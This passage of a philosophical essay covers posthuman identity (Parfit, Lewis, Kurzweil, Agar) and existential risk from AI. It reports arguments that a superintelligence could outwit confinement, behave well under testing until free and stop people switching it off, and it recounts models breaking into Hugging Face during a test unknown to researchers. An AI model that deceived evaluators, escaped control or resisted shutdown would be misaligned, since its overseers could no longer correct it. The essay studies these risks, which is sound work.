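A Spike would make several of his conditions hard to meet. If new enhancements arrived every few months, people would have to choose the next one before they knew what the last had done to them. Anyone who stopped for a few years might no longer be able to follow their old friends' conversations. Children take about twenty years to grow up, alongside others of the same age and with help from adults who have already done it. The first posthumans would have nobody to help them who had already been through the change.

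Animalism, the view that each of us is a human organism, most easily allows that transformed people would still be us, because an organism that became a thousand times cleverer would be the same organism. On this view, the change threatens what people care about rather than their identity. In Bostrom's own story of a person in the first stages of becoming posthuman, the person stops spending weekends in the pub with old friends and makes new friends with more serious interests. The person is glad of the change, though the old friends may not be.

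### Slow change across generations

If the change took a thousand years and people still lived for about eighty, nobody would live through all of it. On each of the three approaches, our distant descendants would be different individuals from us, just as we are from our medieval ancestors. So any worry about them has to be about their species or what they care about.

No sharp line separates a species from the one it evolved from. Every child belongs to the same species as its parents, yet a long chain of parents and children connects us to ancestors who were not *Homo sapiens*. Parfit made a similar point about nations, and *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) illustrates it with England before and after 1066. Once we know how much the population, territory and institutions changed, whether it was the same nation is partly a matter of choice. Similarly, if we knew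 everything about our descendants' bodies and minds, whether to call them human would be a decision about how to use the word.

Whether transformed people would care about the same things we do is an empirical question. Love, jokes and mourning survived the rise of farming and industry, but human brains hardly changed during that time. If parents could redesign their children's brains, those parts of life might not survive. A slow pace would still help, because each generation could see the results of the last changes before making more.

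### Methuselah and the speed of change

In a 1976 essay, Lewis tested his theory on Methuselah, who lives for 969 years in the Bible. Lewis supposed that Methuselah's memories, plans and traits gradually fade until nothing directly connects his later mind to his earlier one.

Lewis defines a person as a set of life stages, each related to all the others by connectedness and continuity, that is as large as possible. NYU's *Lewis* (2001) explains that without the last condition, someone's Tuesdays would count as a separate person. If the relation holds only between stages up to 137 years apart, Methuselah's body contains seven people who live one after another, with ten years left over. It also contains infinitely many others who overlap with them, since a new span starts at every moment. Lewis admitted that any cut-off is more or less arbitrary.

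Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, replied that saying Methuselah "will be a different person" can mean either that he will have changed or that he will no longer exist. Parfit thought a new individual would take Methuselah's place only if the chain of continuity broke, and Methuselah's never does. According to *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001), Parfit's position is the usual one among psychological theorists, who think that a future person can be you even if no direct connections remain.

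Lewis and Parfit differ over whether the amount of change matters or its speed. Suppose an enhancement leaves someone with only 1% of their present memories, plans and traits. For Lewis, that person has been replaced if 1% is below his cut-off, whether the change took a week or a century. Parfit's criterion depends on how strongly each day is connected to the next. In *Reasons and Persons* he suggested that the connection is strong enough if it includes at least half of the direct connections that normally hold between one day and the next.

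| Time taken to lose 99% | Connections kept each day | Does Parfit's chain hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 99.87% | Yes |
| Seven days | 52% | Yes, just |
| Six days | 46% | No |

On Parfit's criterion, then, whether a transformed person is still the same individual depends on the speed of the change, but even a near-total change that took only a week would preserve identity. It is hard to believe that anything important depends on the difference between six days and seven, which supports Parfit's view that identity is not what matters. Connectedness comes in degrees, and he argued that it is not irrational to care less about your distant future if few of your present hopes and loves will survive into it. The amount of change therefore affects how much you should care about the person you will become, even if the change is slow enough for that person to be you. For an animalist, neither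 the amount nor the speed affects identity as long as the organism lives.

The philosopher Walter Glannon argues that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable because the psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves could not last that long. Bostrom replies that people can have projects that take centuries, and that a better memory would preserve the connections. He adds that Glannon's argument would also make it undesirable for a small child to grow up. An essay on Big Questions Online similarly argues that people still have reason to care about themselves after a sudden religious or political conversion.

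In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014), from his doctoral dissertation, Max More suggests that losing connectedness may matter less when the change moves people towards who they would ideally like to be. This fits how people think about learning or recovering from an addiction, but it assumes that their ideals stay the same during the change.

### Kurzweil's argument for gradual merger

Kurzweil expects people to become posthuman by gradually adding machines to their brains. In *The Singularity Is Near* he argues that this would preserve them, because a person is a pattern and not a particular piece of matter. The body replaces most of its molecules within weeks or months, much as new water flows through the same eddy in a river. Nobody thinks this kills us, so gradually replacing neurons with circuits that keep the pattern should not kill us either.

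Kurzweil acknowledges that gradually replacing a person's parts would produce the same being as a scan, and he agrees that a scanned copy made while he was still alive would not be him. He replies that if gradual replacement ended a person, the body's ordinary replacement of its own material would do so all the time.

That answer works best when replacement leaves the mind as it was. Merger, as Kurzweil describes it, would change the mind as well. Weir quotes his prediction that the biological part of our intelligence will become "of increasingly little consequence". Suppose the machine part starts at 1% of the size of the biological part and doubles every year. It overtakes the biological part within seven years, and after twenty it is about 10,000 times as large. Each year's mind contains the whole of the previous one. If the brain then died, the combined mind would lose only about a ten-thousandth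 of itself. Kurzweil would say the person lives on, while an animalist would say the person has died and left behind a machine with their memories.

Gradual change does not settle whether the person survives, because small steps can add up to a large difference, as with shades of paint. Someone could therefore hold that survival comes in degrees, so that the person who begins the merger survives almost completely after one year and hardly at all after twenty. Chalmers finds this unconvincing for neuron replacement, where the patient's mind works the same way throughout. It is more convincing for merger, where the old memories and aims become a tiny part of a much larger mind. Whether the person is lost then depends on how much those memories and aims still influence what the larger mind does.

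Weir raises a different problem, which he thinks is fatal to the usual case for becoming posthuman. People want to become posthuman so that they themselves can escape death, and they think this is possible because a person is only a pattern. But if Parfit is right, identity does not matter on the pattern view, so the reason for wanting to become posthuman disappears. Some philosophers reply that people should simply transfer the value they place on identity to the pattern. Weir compares this to learning that an amethyst has no magical power to prevent drunkenness, after which anyone who valued it for that power could reasonably stop valuing it.

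The problem with Weir's argument is that it also applies to ordinary life. If the pattern view is true, it applies to the person who will wake up in your bed tomorrow, and few people would stop caring about that person. Parfit himself thought it reasonable to place some value on psychological continuity. But Weir is right that this value would shrink as the connections weakened, so psychological continuity gives people more reason to want modest changes than radical ones.

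### Agar's case for refusing

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) that people can rationally refuse radical enhancement. His targets include Kurzweil and Bostrom (Penguin Random House, *Humanity's End*). He does not oppose all enhancement, and had earlier defended parents' right to enhance their future children if this enriched the children's life plans (Bronstein, *Book review*, 2010).

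His central claim, as the philosopher Neil Levy summarises it in a comment on Wellcome Collection's *Humanity's End*, is that the value of experiences is relative to a species, which gives us a strong reason to remain human. The experiences that make a human life good, such as human friendship or raising human children, might mean little to a posthuman. If posthumans were delighted with their lives, that would be evidence that the life is good for them, but you would be judging it by your current values. Asking them would not settle the matter, for the same reason that asking L. A. Paul's vampires does not help.

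Agar also treats uploading as a bet, adapting Blaise Pascal's wager about belief in God. If the upload is you and is conscious, you gain a better life. Otherwise you die. Suppose you have a chance p of surviving, and the uploaded life would be worth V times as much as the life you would have if you refused. The bet is worth taking only if p × V is more than 1. If V is 10, you break even at a 10% chance of surviving. But Agar expects that people who refused would by then have excellent medicine and long lives, so V might be much lower. If V is 1.2, you would need to be more than 83% sure of surviving. If you took your chance to be 27%, the share of philosophers who called uploading survival, V would have to be more than about 3.7.

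The main reply to Agar is that people often come to value what they could not foresee. A child of five cannot see the point of a career or a love affair, and it would be a mistake to let the child decide never to grow up. Bostrom argues that if people normally matured into posthumans, we would see failing to do so as a misfortune. He also describes a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley, and thinks they could reasonably suppose that the land beyond the mountains holds something valuable. People are poor judges even of familiar goods. In a survey he cites, only 27% wanted to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64% said that reaching 100 would be worth a lifetime of eating carefully, exercising and not smoking.

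History also supports the reply, since few people today would return to the life of a medieval peasant, although a peasant might have been horrified by ours. But that change took place over many generations, so nobody had to give up a settled medieval life to live a modern one. A five-year-old has few settled commitments to lose, while an adult may have a marriage, a faith and a life's work. Bostrom accepts that such a commitment could make becoming posthuman bad for a particular person, but he thinks most commitments would survive the change.

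The reply therefore weakens Agar's claim that we have a strong reason to remain human, because it gives some reason to think that people who refuse transformation might miss much that they cannot yet appreciate. But it does not show that refusing is irrational. The foragers near Hagen kept their way of life alongside farmers for more than 2,000 years, and it would be odd to call them irrational just because farmers' descendants are glad to have farms.

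Agar's reason applies most clearly to adults deciding for themselves. A child enhanced from birth would have no human way of life to give up, so the parents could not appeal to the child's existing attachments. They could still want a child whose joys and troubles they can understand.

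## Whether humanity would survive the transition

Agar assumes that people who refuse to become posthuman could go on living beside those who accept. The survival half of premise (6) is about whether they could, and whether anyone would be left at all. People who predict that humanity will survive, or won't, may have any of these outcomes in mind:

- **Extinction.** Everyone dies, and nothing that came from us carries on.
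- **Replacement.** Humans die out, but machines or other minds that they made live on.
- **Survival without control.** People stay alive, perhaps in comfort, while machines or a small group make every decision that matters.
- **Survival in changed form.** People or their descendants turn into posthumans. There may be no *Homo sapiens* left, although nobody killed them.

Writers disagree about which of these count as survival. Moravec welcomed replacement, and in *Mind Children* (1988) he described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants and heirs. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom distinguishes between a species that ends by turning into something else and one that dies out with no continuation. He defines an existential catastrophe as the annihilation of intelligent life that began on Earth, or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. By that definition, replacement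 by machines with rich lives of their own might not be a catastrophe, while a comfortable but permanent captivity probably would be. In *Humanity's End*, Agar regards even survival in changed form as a serious loss.

### Vinge's fears and Broderick's scenarios

In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that a posthuman era could be "pretty bad". Physical extinction was one possibility, but he thought there might be worse ones, given the many ways people use animals. Minds about as capable as ours might become components of larger machines, doing jobs such as signal processing with a single-mindedness that we would consider insane. These minds might also be the closest thing to a human being left.

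Vinge did not think a ban on such machines could prevent this. Each advance in automation gives its owner an economic and military advantage, so a country that forbade them would only ensure that someone else built them first. He also thought confinement would fail. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. In the minute they take to consider a request, the prisoner has nearly two years to plan the next one. He argued that strict built-in rules would make a machine less capable, so competitors would build freer ones. Apart from the argument about confinement, his case depends on competition, and it would weaken if the main competitors could agree and check on one another.

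Broderick sorted possible futures into those with a Spike and those without one. In his Perth talk, the futures without a Spike included a nuclear war or asteroid strike that comes first, slow change that continues much as before, and computers that reach the human level and then stop improving. They also included a polluted, overcrowded world in which the survivors wish they had died. The futures with a Spike differed mainly in what started it, such as self-improving AI, enhanced brains, uploading, biotechnology, or machines that assemble goods from molecules.

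Most of the disasters in his scheme therefore happen without a Spike, a useful reminder that people could die out even if technology stopped advancing. The question is whether a Spike would make survival more or less likely than slower change would.

### Bostrom's four futures

Bostrom divides humanity's possible futures into four types: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. He thinks this is unlikely because it needs a cause strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but never strong enough to kill everyone. On a plateau, technology levels off not far above its present state. Here he counts a society as posthuman if its circumstances have changed radically, for instance by having more than a trillion people or an average lifespan of more than 500 years.

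He considers three things that might hold humanity on a plateau for ever.

- **Physics.** No known law forbids the technologies that would lead to a posthuman condition.
- **Difficulty.** A long series of feasible steps would delay people but not stop them. A permanent halt would need a barrier across every route, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI.
- **Choice.** Humanity could decide to stop, but the decision would have to hold in every country for tens of thousands of years. Enforcing it might take mind control or total surveillance, which could themselves change human life beyond recognition.

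A plateau is also unlikely to last indefinitely if there is even a small, constant chance of leaving it. At 1% per century, the chance of still being on it is 37% after 10,000 years and less than 0.01% after 100,000. The chance of leaving would have to shrink quickly for the plateau to last. Bostrom allows that a very stable government with strong powers of surveillance might achieve this.

In the very long run, he expects humanity either to die out or to become posthuman. His reasoning holds over 100,000 years but is of little use for predicting this century. It does not require a Spike, because slow technological progress would lead to the same result.

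Bostrom reports that the philosopher John Leslie put the chance that humanity would fail to survive the next five centuries at 30%. Bostrom himself had called it misguided to put the chance of an existential catastrophe, with no time limit, below 25%. He adds that Rees gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving this century, although Rees was writing about our present civilisation, which could collapse without the species dying out. Bostrom also warns that people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it.

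### How speed could be the danger

The simplest worry about speed is that dangerous abilities would arrive before defences against them. Suppose researchers discover a new way to cause mass death every ten years, and a defence takes two years to build and distribute. The world is exposed for two years in every ten. If the discoveries come ten times as fast and defences still take two years, the world faces two undefended threats at a time, on average.

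Defences might speed up too, but probably not as much. Moderna settled the design of its covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020. American regulators authorised it that December, after clinical trials that would have been necessary however good the design was.

Institutions also take time to learn from mistakes. The first atomic bomb exploded in 1945, but the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did not come into force until 1970, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown the danger of nuclear war. Faster invention would leave institutions less time to learn.

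Faster progress can also turn a small lead into a decisive one. If capability doubles every two years, a country that is six months ahead is 19% more capable than its rival. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. How much power that brings depends on factories and armies, which grow more slowly, and on whether the rival can steal or copy the methods.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate prediction. The median expert thought that a global catastrophe caused by AI this century was about five times as likely if AI progressed rapidly until 2030 as if it progressed slowly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this was because faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether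 smaller disasters would frighten governments into action before a very large one happened.

The main objection is that a catastrophe would take more than fast thinking. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that a superintelligent system would also have to quickly get the knowledge it needed, quickly turn that knowledge into control over the world, and then misuse it. In his simulations, a searcher that always chose the best idea took 9.4 units of time to finish when tests were quick and 902 when each test lasted a hundred times as long.

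This follows largely from his assumption that a test takes the same time however clever the tester is. The assumption is reasonable for growing cells or building a reactor but not for breaking into computers, and Luuk accepts this exception. He also accepts that a machine could exploit an existing dangerous system that is poorly safeguarded.

Recent incidents were digital. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Other developers then disclosed similar cases. The break-ins frightened many people and led to calls for regulation, which is how institutions are supposed to learn, but the people in charge noticed them only after they had happened.

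### Yudkowsky and Soares on superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the most pessimistic case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They do not offer a percentage, and International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) observes that the title is the argument. Its steps are roughly these:

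1. Nothing limits intelligence to the human level, so companies that keep going will build machines far better than people at planning and invention.
2. Engineers grow these systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, and nobody can inspect the result to see what it is trying to do.
3. Good behaviour in training is therefore compatible with many aims. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans went on to invent contraception.
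4. Since energy and materials help with most goals, a superintelligence would take resources that people need to live, and it would stop anyone from switching it off.
5. People learn to make most technologies safe by failing and trying again. After the first failure with a superintelligence, nobody would be left to try again.

The argument does not assume that the machine hates anyone. It applies only to machines built with methods like today's, so its second or third step would fail if developers had better ways to read and shape a system's aims.

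The comparison with evolution is the weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Evolution could not look ahead, whereas trainers can test a system in thousands of situations and correct it. They can answer that a clever enough system would recognise the tests and behave well until it no longer had to.

Critics also dispute the fourth step. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a machine that cared about people even slightly could spare them and lose almost nothing. Yudkowsky has replied that a billionaire could also give you 77 dollars without noticing, but doesn't. The reply is fair against anyone who expects a machine to spare people just because it would lose little by doing so. But many billionaires do give small parts of their fortunes to strangers, so the outcome depends on whether training leaves the machine with any concern for people, which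 nobody can yet measure in a system that powerful.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without any machine rebelling, as several social systems each drift away from human influence. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. If machines could do all of this better and more cheaply, each institution would have less reason to serve people.

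The changes would also reinforce one another. A company that replaced its staff would have more money for lobbying, and a government that collected its taxes from machines could more easily ignore voters who objected. Many political scientists think something similar happens in states that rely on oil revenue, where rulers depend less on their citizens' taxes.

Suppose machines run 1% of an economy and people run the rest. If the machine-run part grows by 30% a year and the human-run part by 2%, the two are equal after 19 years. After 40 years, people run about 0.6% of the economy, although their part has more than doubled. This shift happens without any deaths or a moment at which anyone takes over.

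One objection is that people would still own the machines and could vote to share the proceeds. Norway has stayed democratic with its oil wealth, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and it has always depended on its citizens' labour. Another objection is that some people would remain in charge if each machine obeyed its owner. But there would be very few of them, and everyone else would be in much the same position as if no human were in charge.

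The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives some idea of how likely such a concentration of power is. The median expert estimated that, if AI progresses rapidly, there is a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

This argument does not require superintelligence, and it allows for much slower change than Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does. It is also harder to test, because people might gradually lose control while gaining more money and better medicine every year.

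### What experts estimate

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was about the probability of AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Kauk (2026) in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 1,321 researchers answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

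AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median had doubled to 10% while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. Because this majority is so narrow, the median could easily fall back, so the doubling probably overstates the change in opinion. Only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and staff of the leading companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

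The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about a different event, in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, which began with 339 experts.

In an older study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI worked together on their forecasts. Everyone in the concerned group was a specialist, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

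| Who answered | Event | Median or group forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 10% |
| Concerned specialists | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
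| Sceptics | The same | 0.12% |

The rows measure different outcomes. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive, so it would not be extinction. Gradual disempowerment would count in the researchers' surveys but not in the expert panel's, because it need not kill anyone.

The concerned specialists' and the sceptics' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of about 170, and their forecasting records do not show who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters with specialists on 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and finds that they did about equally well.

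Some well-known researchers give higher or nearer-term figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in 2026 that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it.

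*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that 272 experts thought 18 of 24 risks from AI had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But a financial loss of 100 billion dollars counted as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. He thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written, so their answers add nothing to the human estimates.

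These numbers show that many informed people take the danger seriously. They are opinions about an event that has never happened, so they cannot show how large the danger is.

### The time of perils and the case for speed

Some writers expect a short dangerous period, often called the time of perils, followed by lasting safety. Bostrom gives three reasons for thinking so. Superintelligent planners could prevent later disasters, colonies on other planets would spread the risk, and any technology that was going to destroy us would have done so by then.

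Thorstad questions this in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022), a working paper. Naudé cites Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would last another five centuries on average. If it fell to one in 10,000 after this century, the average would be more than 8,000 centuries.

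A long future therefore depends almost entirely on risk falling later. Thorstad finds the reasons for expecting this weak. He doubts that self-sufficient colonies will exist soon enough to help, or that they would protect against the most serious risks, such as a hostile superintelligence, which could follow people to Mars.

His argument grants that the risk is high, so it does not show that the transition is safe. It weakens the hope that surviving the transition would make humanity permanently safe, and it lowers the estimated benefit of making this century safer. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying technology by more than ten million years. If the risk stays at one in six per century, the same reduction lengthens the average future by about six years. Whether a long delay is worthwhile therefore depends on whether the risk would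 fall sharply after the transition, and superintelligence is the most plausible cause of such a fall.

Stopping technological progress also carries risks. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that a society stuck at a dangerous level of technology remains at risk until a catastrophe happens, while a richer one can afford more protection. If nuclear weapons and engineered diseases carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, the risk over 500 years is 39%. If faster progress brought defences that ended the risk after 50 years, the total would be about 5%.

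Moving quickly through a dangerous situation reduces the risks that last only as long as the situation does. Other risks come with a particular step, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Hurrying towards that step does not make it safer and leaves less time to prepare. Bostrom made this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014).

Progress also saves lives directly. About 60 million people die each year, mostly from diseases and the effects of ageing, so if AI would eventually cure many of these conditions, more people would die with each year of delay. Bostrom also expects the technologies that create new risks to provide better vaccines, diagnostics and antiviral drugs. These benefits are a strong reason not to delay medicine, but a weaker reason not to pause for a few months before building the most powerful systems, since supporters of a pause are not asking anyone to stop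 using existing AI to look for cures.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Insider.gr reports that in September Amodei called for slower development and independent evaluators, and that Altman told OpenAI's staff he was open to slowing down.

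In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies for the leading AI developers. Governments could block risky training. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The wait would set a minimum generation time, which by Ord's theorem rules out a vertical asymptote. It could considerably slow an explosion in software but would barely affect one that depended on building factories.

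*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for every relevant company and government to jointly halt the race to build superintelligence. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

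David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (*AI leaders beg*, Axios, December 2026), meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit, for instance by making them too expensive for newcomers. The suspicion is reasonable, because the leading companies can best afford evaluators and lawyers, and a newcomer would have to pay for them too as soon as it caught up. But the required wait would also hold back the leaders, who have the most to gain from using their newest model to build the next. A company can profit from a rule that also makes people safer, so the charge does not settle whether the plan would work.

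Vinge's objection is more serious. If one country slows down, another may build the technology first, and the slower country loses influence over what happens. Bostrom's reasons for doubting that humanity could give up a technology are less of an obstacle to a slowdown, because he was considering a permanent ban, and a slowdown only needs to last until people know how to build the next system safely. A slowdown does need the cooperation of the few countries and companies that can train the largest models.

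### The silence of the sky

Our galaxy is more than ten billion years old, and nobody has found any sign of another civilisation in it. Hanson suggested in the 1990s that an obstacle, which he named the Great Filter, stops nearly all lifeless planets from producing civilisations that spread across space. If the obstacle lies ahead of us, the Spike is an obvious candidate.

Naudé proposes that the filter is the Industrial Revolution. He compares economic growth to a tumour that stops growing once it is large enough to kill its host, and he expects growth to end within 400 years, or about 26 years after superintelligence is invented. The comparison is weak because a tumour cannot change what it feeds on, while economies have moved from wood to coal and from coal to sunlight.

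*SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026) offers the less gloomy explanation that advanced civilisations soon become invisible to us. Garrett assumes that we can detect a civilisation only while its technology lies between the weakest we could notice and the strongest we would recognise. If the upper limit is a million times the lower, a civilisation whose technology doubles every 25 years stays detectable for about 500 years. With a doubling time of five years, it stays detectable for about 100 years, and with one of less than a year, for under 20. Few such civilisations would be detectable when we happened to look.

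Garrett acknowledges that abandoned beacons and giant structures around stars could remain visible for much longer. Rapid change alone does not explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, unless nearly every civilisation avoids building such things.

Extermination by machines is also a poor explanation for the silence, since the machines would still be there and could spread as their makers might have done. The silence counts against the idea that civilisations often arise near us, survive a Spike and then rebuild whole galaxies. But we would find the same silence if life hardly ever begins, and in that case it is not evidence about our own chances.
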